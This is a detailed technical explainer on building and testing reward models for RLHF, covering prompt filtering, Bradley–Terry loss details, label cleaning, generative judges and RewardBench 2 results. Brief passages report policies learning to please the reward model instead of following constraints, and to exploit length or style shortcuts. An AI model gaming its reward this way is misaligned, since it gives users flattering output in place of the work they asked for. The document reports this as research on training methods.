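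HelpSteer3 failed for Amazon, yet it supplied about 36,000 of the 82,000 pairs behind NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade. The reward models may explain the difference. NVIDIA trained its reward model on those pairs, and at 72 billion parameters it was nine times the size of Amazon's. Wang and colleagues also found that larger reward models handled unfamiliar rollouts better. The two projects differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but a developer should be wary of calling a prompt set good or bad without specifying the reward model.

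For the final run, Chang and colleagues used GRPO with a linear length penalty, which lowers the score of an overlong response only if its original score is positive. The reward model's zero point is arbitrary, yet it determines which overlong responses are penalized. The researchers don't report a run without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

They released the checkpoint from iteration 29, which gained about 6 points on Arena-Hard v2's hard prompts and 14 on its creative writing prompts. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, compared the model's responses with those of an early GPT-4. A different model supplied the reward, so the policy is less likely to have merely learned to score well with its own reward model. However, the team tracked the reward model's scores on Arena-Hard v2 prompts throughout the run. If those scores influenced the choice of checkpoint, the final results may be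 slightly too high.

Other abilities mostly held steady. In the run's own evaluations, IFBench, a test of instruction following, went from 80.0 to 80.7. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, went from 85.0 to 83.75, and AIME 2025 stayed at 90.0. Seal-0, a test of searching the web when the results conflict, may be an exception. Its score fell from 54.0 to 51.4 between the previous stage and the released model, although scores on two other search benchmarks barely changed.

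### Filtering by subject

The simplest way to filter prompts is to remove subjects that the reward model scores inaccurately, particularly when a better check exists. Wang and colleagues removed mathematics and competitive programming from this stage because later stages would train on both with exact checks. In early experiments, leaving the mathematics prompts in had lowered their model's AIME 2025 score by 2%.

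That figure is weak evidence by itself. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a drop of two percentage points is less than one problem, and Chang and colleagues dismiss changes of 2.6 to 2.8 points on AIME as not meaningful for this reason. Wang and colleagues also give no details of the comparison. Leaving such prompts out is still sensible, because a learned reward adds little when answers can be checked exactly.

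Instruction following is harder to separate out, because almost every prompt contains an instruction. After this stage, Nemotron-Cascade improved on nearly every benchmark except IFEval, which checks whether responses obey exact constraints such as a word limit. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the similarity between their training prompts and IFEval's. They also note that the reward model gives higher scores for qualities people like, which can conflict with following a constraint exactly, so on such prompts the policy learns to please rather than to follow the constraint. Later training more than made up the loss, and the finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.2 on IFEval, compared with 70.8 after SFT.

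### Filtering by difficulty

When rewards are verifiable, developers commonly remove prompts that are too easy or too hard. GRPO learns from differences between rollouts on the same prompt, so a prompt teaches nothing if every rollout passes or every rollout fails. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, and each of G rollouts simply passes or fails, the chance of learning nothing is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

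If the policy solves a prompt 99% of the time, the chance that all 16 rollouts succeed is about 85%, but it is only about 3% if the policy solves the prompt 80% of the time.

For Rufus-Air's reasoning stage, Chang and colleagues dropped prompts that the policy solved more than 80% of the time or never solved. For the coding stage, they dropped prompts that the policy solved in all four trial attempts but kept those it never solved.

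This filter does not carry over directly to a learned reward, which almost never gives two responses exactly the same score. However, the differences between scores may be noise. GRPO usually divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which can make small differences count as much as large ones. In an example from Chang and colleagues, one of 16 rollouts succeeds, and it gets the same boost whether it beats the rest by 1.0 or by 0.1.

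Two runs in Rufus-Air's search stage, where an LLM judge supplied the reward, tested this by differing only in whether they divided by the standard deviation. The run without the division did better on held-out questions at every matched evaluation, scoring between 55.8 and 64.8, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for the other. The experiment compared training rules, not prompts, but it suggests a reason to avoid prompts on which all the rollouts are about equally good: the reward model will still rank those rollouts, and the policy will learn from the ranking.

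### Filtering by reliability

A more direct approach is to estimate how reliable the reward will be on each prompt. In 2025, Apple trained a separate reward model only for choosing prompts. The company had found that human graders disagreed on about 20–30% of its preference data, usually when the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure. Such labels give a reward model little information for scoring responses to such prompts.

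Apple's selection model had two extra outputs to measure how consistent the preference data were. One checked whether the label for the better response agreed with the ranking implied by the responses' predicted helpfulness, and the other checked whether the helpfulness labels agreed with the helpfulness implied by the predicted rewards. Apple then grouped prompts by meaning and picked the most consistent ones from each group. This keeps a range of topics, whereas picking the most consistent prompts overall could have filled the set with a few easy subjects.

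Apple reported that switching from its previous prompt set to the new one raised scores by 4% on Arena-Hard, 7% on the science test GPQA and 5% on the mathematics test MATH-500. It also raised human ratings of overall satisfaction by 1.3–2.0% across locales. This is one of the few cases where a developer has published numbers for a change of prompts. The two sets may have differed in more than the selection method, though, so some of the gain could have come from other changes to the data.

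## Training the reward model

Nearly all of a reward model's weights come from an existing language model, and the code that trains it is short. The hard parts are getting good labels and handling a few details that are easy to get wrong without noticing.

### From language model to scorer

At every token, a language model computes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers that represents the text so far. Its last layer turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. A reward model replaces this layer with a scalar head and keeps the rest of the language model. The scalar head multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. If the vector has 4,096 entries, the head has 4,096 weights and usually a constant, the bias, that is added to the sum.

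*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes an open reproduction of the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues and documents more than 20 details of the process. One is that the head's starting weights are drawn at random with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1), where d is the length of the vector. Stiennon and colleagues' paper omits the square root by mistake, though their code includes it. For a vector with 4,096 entries, following the paper's formula would make the starting weights 64 times too small.

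The score comes from the vector at the response's final token. A language model processes text from left to right, so only this vector can reflect the whole response. The training loss also applies only at the final token, so the head's outputs at earlier tokens are meaningless. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the head outputs −4.87 at a summary's first token and 0.65 at its end-of-text token, so the summary's score is 0.65.

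Reward model training usually starts from the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues instead started InstructGPT's final reward model from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language tasks, mostly for historical reasons, and found similar results with plain GPT-3 or an SFT model. They used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was less stable and using it greatly increased the compute PPO needed.

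*RewardBench 2* found in 2025 that the starting model can matter a good deal. With the same preference data, the best reward model built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9 on the benchmark, where guessing gives about 25. The best one built on an SFT version scored 68.2, and the best one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. The starting model's strengths also carried over to the reward model. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, beat even 70-billion-parameter Llama ones on that subject. But policies improved much less when their reward model was built on a model post-trained differently from the policy, so the policy's own SFT checkpoint is still the safest starting point.

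### The loss for one pair

When a labeller prefers response w to response l, the Bradley–Terry model turns their scores into a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_w − r_l))

loss = −log P

Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.2. The gap is 1, so the probability is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. If the labeller had chosen the other response, the probability would be 0.269 and the loss 1.313. Equal scores give a loss of 0.693, roughly the loss at the start of training.

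The gradient of each pair's loss with respect to the gap between its two scores has magnitude 1 − P. In the example, this is 0.269 if the scores agree with the label and 0.731 if they disagree. Once the gap reaches 4 in the right direction, it is only 0.018. Training therefore concentrates on pairs whose scores disagree with their labels, which include many of the pairs that the labellers got wrong.

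### Why developers centre the scores

Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives 6.2 and 5.2. The gap is still 1, so the probability and the loss stay the same. The training data therefore cannot determine the zero point of the scores. A different constant could even be added for each prompt, since the loss only compares responses to the same prompt.

In their reproduction, Huang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model four times with different random seeds. The average score on validation data varied widely across those runs, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, while accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.003.

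After training, developers choose a bias that makes a reward of zero a useful reference point. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that their labellers' demonstrations scored 0 on average, and Huang and colleagues did the same with human-written summaries. A positive score then means that a response is above the average for the human-written ones.

In principle, centring does not change which policy is best, because it shifts the reward of every response by the same constant. Without it, though, PPO's value model would have to learn the offset first. Developers also sometimes mix fixed numbers into the reward, such as a set score for unfinished responses, and whether that score is harsh or lenient depends on where the reward model's scores are centred.

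Multiplying the scores by a constant changes the loss because it scales the gaps between them. Doubling the scores also makes the same KL penalty half as strong relative to the reward.

### Many pairs from one prompt

InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine produces 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because that pass could include eight separate updates on the same response.

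They fixed this by treating all the pairs from a prompt as one batch element. The model scores each of the nine responses once, the code computes 36 losses from those scores, and the update uses the average loss. This stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on validation pairs. It also takes less compute, since handling the 36 pairs separately would mean scoring responses 72 times. Averaging also keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four, which gives only six pairs.

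Public datasets often list one pair per row, so the problem can return unnoticed. A developer can check for it by counting the rows that share a prompt, and can then group those rows before training.

### One epoch or two

Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model for a single epoch, or one pass over the training data, because further passes quickly made its loss on validation pairs worse. Training for one epoch became standard practice. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by up to 50% made little difference to their results.

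*RewardBench 2* tested that practice with several learning rates, two starting models and two collections of preference pairs. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Starting model | Preference pairs | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
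| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu 3 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

Reward models trained for two epochs scored higher than those trained for one at the two lower learning rates, but lower at the highest. A third epoch never improved on the second. Two reward models with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1, so some of the gains could be due to chance, but the gains of 2.9 and 3.5 points look real.

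These results don't necessarily contradict the InstructGPT finding. Ouyang and colleagues tracked the loss, while the benchmark measures how often the model chooses correctly, and one can improve while the other worsens. For example, if extra training triples every gap, accuracy stays the same, but a pair with a gap of 1 in the wrong direction ends up with a gap of 3, and its loss rises from 1.31 to 3.05. With a low learning rate, it seems worth trying both one and two epochs and comparing their accuracy on validation pairs.

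### Padding, truncation and dropout

Responses differ in length, so training code fills up the shorter ones in a batch with a padding token. To find the score, the code of Huang and colleagues looks for the first padding token and steps back one place, which should land on the end-of-text token. If a project also uses the end-of-text token as padding, as many do, the same search would stop at the real end-of-text token and step back to the last word or punctuation mark. In the summary mentioned above, it would return 0.24, the output at the final question mark, instead of 0.65. This error is easy to miss because the code doesn't crash and 0.24 looks like a reasonable score.

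The same shortcut also causes a problem during SFT. Training code ignores padding, so if the end-of-text token is also the padding token, the code ignores it and the model never learns to stop. Its responses then run to the length limit, and the reward model has to score text without the end-of-text token, the only token at which its score is meaningful. Using a separate padding token prevents this.

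Truncation causes similar trouble. Cutting a response short removes its end-of-text token, and may also remove the mistake that made the response worse. If the prompt alone fills the available length, neither response remains and the model learns nothing from the pair. When a Reddit post was too long, Huang and colleagues dropped its last paragraph instead of cutting it off in mid-sentence. They also had to allow more tokens for responses than in SFT, because summaries were up to 169 tokens long in the preference data and up to 53 in the SFT data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, allowed 16,000 tokens per example to avoid truncating most of their data.

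Two quick tests catch most of these faults. The first checks that the score comes from the end-of-text token in every training example. The second scores the same response with different padding, which should barely change the score. Huang and colleagues found an average difference of about 0.0005 between left and right padding for their largest model.

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Huang and colleagues disabled it in all three kinds of training, mainly because PPO relies on the model giving the same token probabilities each time it processes the same text. A reward model that scores rollouts with dropout on will also give the same response a different score each time.

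### Noise in the labels

Even careful labellers often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group on 77.3%. This disagreement limits a reward model's measured accuracy. If labellers are interchangeable and agree 72.6% of the time, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual label between 72.6% and 83.6% of the time. The lower figure applies if labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the higher one if the majority is the same size on every pair. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4% on labellers from their training groups, which should be compared with that range rather than with 100%.

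Random disagreement between labellers does limited harm. If one labeller in five would choose the worse of two responses, the loss is lowest when the model gives the better one an 80% chance of being preferred, which means a score gap of 1.39. The better response still scores higher, but by less than it would if labellers agreed. Errors that labellers share are more serious. If labellers tend to favour longer responses, for example, the model learns to give longer responses higher scores.

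In an extreme case, *RewardBench 2* trained three reward models on deliberately flipped labels. They scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1, while models trained with the same settings on the original labels scored 55.6, 57.2 and 60.0. A score of 6.1 is far below chance, so that model had learned to score worse responses higher. It would have done very well on a validation set with the same flipped labels, which is a good reason to have somebody read a sample of the pairs.

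### The accuracy of an ordinary build

Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes from the open Pythia family. Each started from an SFT model of the same size and made one pass over 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. The reported figures are averages over four random seeds.

| Parameters | Accuracy on validation pairs | Accuracy on news summaries | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
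|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.628 | 0.627 | About 0.4 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.669 | 0.665 | 0.726 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.689 | 0.686 | 0.767 |

The accuracies are modest partly because the validation pairs are unusually varied. They cover 241 pairings of the models and other sources that produced the summaries, while the training pairs cover 47. The reward models did surprisingly well on news articles, which they had never trained on.

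Accuracy varied widely between batches of labels and with the labellers' stated confidence. The smallest model was right on 50.8% of one batch, which is close to chance, and on 77.1% of another. The largest model's accuracy was 76.5% on pairs with the highest confidence rating, 9, and fell to 58.1% at a rating of 6. It then rose to 79.5% at a rating of 1, which puzzled Huang and colleagues. The scale probably runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other, which would mean the model did best where people found the choice easy. This would fit the results around the midpoint of the scale, where there are none for a rating of 5 and accuracy is lowest on either side of it.

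They also trained DPO models on the same pairs in the same order. A DPO model has no scalar head, but it implies a reward for each response, based on how far the response's probability has moved from its probability under the reference model. At all three sizes, these implied rewards ranked validation pairs less accurately than the scalar heads did, possibly because DPO's loss covers every token, so training has to shift many probabilities to express a preference that a scalar head can express with one number.

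### Cleaning labels at scale

By 2025, developers had proposed many changes to the Bradley–Terry loss, but Liu and colleagues found that these brought no consistent gains in the models they compared. They kept the plain loss and worked on the data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, largely from more than 40 public sources, and kept 26 million after two stages of cleaning. The first stage involved people and ran for eight rounds:

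1. Annotators verified a small set of pairs. They could use search engines and ask a language model to run code, but they had to make the final judgement themselves.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the human-verified ones.
3. They searched the unverified pairs for ones that resembled its mistakes. Each human-verified pair that the reward model got wrong brought in up to eight similar pairs, and each one it got right brought in fewer, depending on its confidence.
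4. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples, and the researchers combined their votes.

This produced about a million pairs. The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions automatically. It kept a pair's original label if the label matched the output of either the first-stage reward model or the language models, and also matched the output of a second reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. The second check reduces the chance of keeping a wrong label because the first reward model makes the same error.

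The cleaning seems to have been essential. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve on the model trained on the small starting set. In tests of a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, whereas human verification raised it by 2.3. The gain also depended on what annotators had to work with. It was 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good response should contain, and 3.2 under the full procedure with search engines and other tools.

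The best of the resulting models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Liu and colleagues then took pairs that the cleaning had rejected, swapped the labels and added them to the training data, which raised the average to 88.6. Many of the original labels on those pairs were therefore probably wrong, not just debatable. The starting model also affected the score. The same 26 million pairs gave an average of only 79.3 when the starting model was Qwen3-8B instead of Llama 3.1 8B. Amazon used the Qwen version for Rufus-Air.

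### Generative reward models

A generative reward model keeps the language model's output layer and writes its judgement as text. A typical prompt, from *RM-OPD* (2026), contains a question, two responses, and instructions to write a concise critique based on the criteria that matter most for that question and then give the letter of the better response. The output can be more structured. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains a judge for AI agents that handle personal information. The judge writes a short line of reasoning, states whether each response leaks private information, and gives a preference score from −2 to +2.

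A capable chat model can judge responses from a prompt alone, but training can help. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Qwen3-4B using seven reward-model benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 62.9. Training it to imitate human critiques lowered the average to 61.4, while reinforcement learning on its verdicts raised it to 65.9.

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the judge is the policy and the preference label provides a verifiable reward. The judge writes several judgements of the same pair. Each judgement gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO makes the judgements that matched more likely.

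A judge can easily be right for a bad reason, because there are only two possible verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared judges' critiques with human ones and found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on verdicts, the figure was 44%. In one example, the judge correctly preferred an answer about the French Revolution, but it praised the answer's structure and called both answers factually correct. According to the human critique, the other answer contained historical errors.

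The remedy in that work is to give a correct verdict extra reward if its critique makes the same main points as a human's. Few datasets contain human critiques, so a second model learns to predict this extra reward for the rest. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the method raised the average over seven benchmarks from 61.6 to 63.4. (The paper prints 64.8, but that is not the average of its seven scores.)

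Li and colleagues got much less out of the method when they tried it on other models. It beat training on verdicts alone by 0.3 points on Qwen3-4B and lost by 0.2 on Gemma 3 12B. Their own version first generates a list of key points that a sound critique of the pair should cover. A verifier then counts how many points the critique matches (m), misses (u) and gets wrong (e), and a correct verdict earns extra reward in proportion to

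2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong receives 6/9, or 0.67. If every judgement of a pair has the wrong verdict, GRPO has no correct verdict to reinforce, so the judge revises one judgement using the key points as hints, without the correct label. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs had human critiques. This version averaged 69.2 on Qwen3-4B, 3.3 points more than training on verdicts alone.

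Li and colleagues' judge also produced a better policy. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter chat model for 100 steps against each judge. The model's score on Arena-Hard v2's creative-writing prompts rose from 15.2 to 19.2 with the judge trained only on verdicts, and to 21.4 with their judge.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

GRPO needs a numerical reward for every rollout, but a pairwise verdict only tells developers which of two rollouts is better. Developers can get the rewards in several ways, and the number of judgements required varies widely. The table shows how many judgements each method needs for a group of 16 rollouts.

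| Method | Judgements needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair of rollouts | 120, or 240 with both orders | Cost grows with the square of the group size |
| Run a double-elimination tournament | 30 or 31 | The ranking can depend on who meets whom |
| Compare each rollout with one fixed response | 16 | Results depend on the fixed response |
| Score each rollout on its own | 16 | Many rollouts get the same score |

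*PrivacyAlign* compares every pair, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses the tournament. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which concerns image generation, describes another problem with comparisons: a judge may change its verdict when the two candidates swap places, which gives the policy contradictory feedback about the same pair. Judging each pair in both orders reveals the inconsistency but doubles the number of judgments.

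Scoring rollouts one at a time avoids the problem, but the scores can be too coarse. When *RewardBench 2* had language models rate responses from 1 to 10, they often gave several responses the same rating, and a group of identical scores gives GRPO no training signal. *IRPM* (2026) uses ordinary preference pairs to train a judge that scores responses individually. The judge scores the preferred and the rejected response several times each, and its reward depends on how the two groups of scores compare.

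Each judgement also takes far more compute than a scalar score, because the judge generates it token by token, whereas a scalar reward model processes each rollout once and generates nothing. Suppose that the policy generates 16 rollouts of 1,000 tokens each for a prompt, and that a judgement takes 300 tokens. Comparing every pair then takes 36,000 tokens, more than twice the 16,000 in the rollouts themselves. Having the judge score each rollout once would take 4,800.

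Whether reasoning is worth the extra computation depends on the task. Liu and colleagues compared their scalar models with reasoning models from early 2025 on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs. Their best model trained only on the 26 million cleaned pairs was right on 76.6% of knowledge questions, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini at 67.5%. But o3-mini led by 100% to 78.6% on coding and by 89.8% to 75.5% on reasoning. Working through a response step by step appears to help more when the judge has to check whether something works than when it has to know the answer.

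## Testing the reward model before using it

A reinforcement learning run takes far more compute than scoring a few thousand preference pairs. Developers therefore start with tests that need little compute and run the more demanding ones only on reward models that pass.

| Test | What it requires | Faults it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs, overall and by subgroup | Labelled pairs | Weak learning, or one weak subject |
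| Calibration | The same pairs | Score gaps that are too large or too small |
| Shortcut tests | The same pairs and some rewritten responses | Reliance on length or formatting |
| Public benchmark | Minutes of computing | Weakness compared with other reward models |
| Spread of scores | Several responses per prompt from the policy, without labels | Scores too close together to teach the policy much |
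| Best-of-n sampling | Many responses per prompt and a way to grade them | Poor choices among realistic responses |
| Short training run | Reinforcement learning with each reward model | Faults that appear only in training |

### Tests on held-out pairs

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. Disagreement between labellers limits how high accuracy can go, and an accuracy figure means little without knowing that limit. For InstructGPT, the limit was somewhere between 72.6% and 83.6%.

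A developer can get a better idea of the highest accuracy a reward model could reach by having four people label each test pair. The developer then checks how often the majority choice of three labellers matches the fourth labeller's choice, and how often the reward model's choice does. If the majority matches 78% of the time and the reward model 72%, the reward model's accuracy could rise by at least six percentage points.

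Some disagreement comes from differences between users that aren't in the reward model's input. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which both responses are good by general standards but only one suits the person who asked. Human raters gave the rejected responses 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 for general quality, but only about 1.5 for meeting that user's criteria. Without information about the user, the best model reached 75.94% accuracy in its best subject area. Adding the user's raw history to the prompt lowered accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often passed the original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a short list of likely criteria.

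Average accuracy can also hide poor performance in one category. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which Amazon downloaded for Rufus-Air, averages 78.4 on the public benchmark *RewardBench 2*. It scores 96.4 on recognising on-topic answers but only 50.0 on following precise instructions, where random guessing would score 25. The low score is consistent with Amazon's trouble with instruction-following prompts.

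The training data can cause such differences. Two of the reward models in *RewardBench 2* started from the same SFT model and had similar average scores (63.5 and 66.7). The one trained on Tulu 3's preference pairs scored 74.3 on factuality and 71.3 on staying on topic, while the one trained on Skywork's pairs scored 62.9 and 93.7. But subgroup scores are noisier than averages. With 160 prompts, a score of 40% has a margin of error of nearly 8 points.

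A calibration test checks whether the gaps between scores are the right size. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 should mean that people prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. To test this, a developer collects the held-out pairs with gaps near 1, counts how often the labels agree with the scores, and repeats the count for other gaps. If the labels agree only 60% of the time at a gap of 1, the reward model is overconfident, because 60% corresponds to a gap of about 0.4. If the other gaps are too large by about the same factor, multiplying all the scores by 0.4 corrects them. Accuracy stays the same, but the developer then has to weaken the KL penalty by the same factor.

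### Tests for shortcuts

A reward model can do well on held-out pairs by relying on a feature that tends to accompany quality, such as length. The simplest check is to compute accuracy separately for pairs in which the preferred response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. Suppose the preferred response is longer in 65% of pairs. A reward model that is right on 85% of those pairs and 42% of the others has an overall accuracy of 70%, but it does worse than chance when the shorter response is preferred.

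A more controlled test compares responses written in different styles. RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues used for their judges, provides three good and three bad responses to each of its 1,327 prompts. Each set of three includes a concise response, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one in Markdown. Comparing every good response with every bad one gives nine pairs per prompt. The most revealing comparison is between a concise good response and a detailed bad one in Markdown, because a reward model that relies on style will prefer the bad one.

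A reward model's scores can also be biased by which language model wrote the response. *RewardBench 2* compared how reward models ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu each ranked responses from their own family slightly higher than the other reward models did. A test set whose responses all come from one family could therefore unfairly favour some reward models.

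Test pairs with deliberately inserted mistakes can make a reward model look better than it is. When the same researchers built their factuality questions, they compared errors that language models made naturally with errors they told the models to make. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect and are presumably closer to what a policy will produce in training.

### How RewardBench 2 works

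*RewardBench 2*, from the Allen Institute for AI and collaborators, contains 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people typed to chatbots. The researchers checked the prompts against 20 common language-model tests and found no overlap. In five of the six domains, the reward model scores one correct response and three incorrect ones, and it gets a point only if the correct response scores highest.

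| Domain | Prompts | Correct response | Incorrect responses | How the researchers checked them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | Break the constraint | Code, then by hand |
| Mathematics | 183 | Right answer | Wrong answers | Majority vote among model answers, then by hand |
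| Safety | 450 | Properly declines a request | Comply with it | Written criteria, then by hand |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question | Checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers | Wrong answers | By hand |

For precise instruction following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same language model. With different models, the test might pair a poor answer that obeyed the constraint with an excellent one that broke it, and people could reasonably disagree about which was better.

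The Ties domain tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally correct answers, which accuracy doesn't measure. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. Suppose red scores 3.0, violet 1.0 and brown 0.5. The ranking is correct, but a policy would gain far more reward by switching from violet to red than by switching from brown to violet, so it would learn to say red every time. The Ties score therefore depends on whether every right answer beats every wrong one and whether the margin between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

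The overall score is a plain average of the six domains, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench, partly because the correct response has to beat three incorrect ones. If the comparisons were independent, a reward model that wins 85% of them would beat all three incorrect responses only 61% of the time. Testing an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about 8 minutes.

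Some later papers score the benchmark differently, so their results are not comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5 under the original rules but 90.1 in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which splits each prompt into three separate pairs and leaves out Ties.

### Best-of-n sampling

A benchmark is useful only if reward models that score higher on it lead to better responses, and best-of-n sampling is the way to check this that takes the least compute. *RewardBench 2* drew 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT for each prompt in seven tests, covering mathematics, coding, factual recall, reasoning, instruction following and general chat. Each of 113 reward models then picked its highest-scoring response, and the researchers graded the picks as the language model's answers. The responses are the same for every reward model, so the developer has to generate them only once.

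The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive domain, and the mathematics domain was especially good at predicting results in mathematics and coding. The researchers chose a fairly weak language model because with stronger ones, too many of the 16 responses were correct, so the choice of reward model made less difference.

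The paper lists both scores for 17 reward models, and the correlation between the scores is 0.92. Without the three very bad models, which were trained on flipped labels, it falls to 0.66. The benchmark therefore separates good reward models from terrible ones better than it ranks the good ones.

### Training 17 policies

The researchers then used those 17 reward models for PPO. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used prompts from Tulu 3's preference data. They scored each policy on nine tests and reported its best checkpoint. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and a model trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. In the table below, the best-of-16 and PPO columns are averages over different sets of tests, so scores can only be compared within a column.

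| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on Tulu 3 pairs, with or without Skywork's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork pairs | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

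In the first row, higher benchmark scores brought no further improvement in the policy once a matched reward model scored about 50. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. For these nine reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few runs.

The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but training a policy against them worked poorly. The one with the top benchmark score raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their post-training, so a reward model can be a bad match for a policy even when the models they were built from are fairly similar. The gap remained when the KL penalty was weakened from 0.05 to 0.0325. Three other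 reward-model benchmarks also failed to reveal the problem.

Reward models trained only on Skywork's pairs also did worse than those whose training data included Tulu 3's. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch between the Skywork prompts and the PPO prompts. But the two datasets also differ in their responses and labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts.

A model can still improve despite such a mismatch. Rufus-Air did so with a reward model built on Qwen3-8B, which belongs to a different family from Rufus-Air's base model. Still, it seems sensible to follow the researchers' advice and apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to your own SFT model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

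### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response in a pair it scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the difference. It makes responses that score above the policy's average more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from that average. If the policy's usual responses all get nearly the same score, each update is tiny.

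Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this using reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores of the policy's own responses are. For a given prompt, it is half the average of

[ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ]²

over pairs of responses y and y′ drawn from the policy.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give each of four responses. One reward model scores them, from worst to best, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. It ranks all six pairs correctly, but the variance of its scores is only 0.000125. Another model scores the same responses, in the same order, 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. It gets one pair wrong, but its variance is 0.085, which is 680 times as high.

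Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so in this example it is almost nine times higher for the perfectly accurate reward model. In a simplified setting, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Training is faster with the inaccurate model because it scores one excellent response far above all the others, even though it ranks the others badly.

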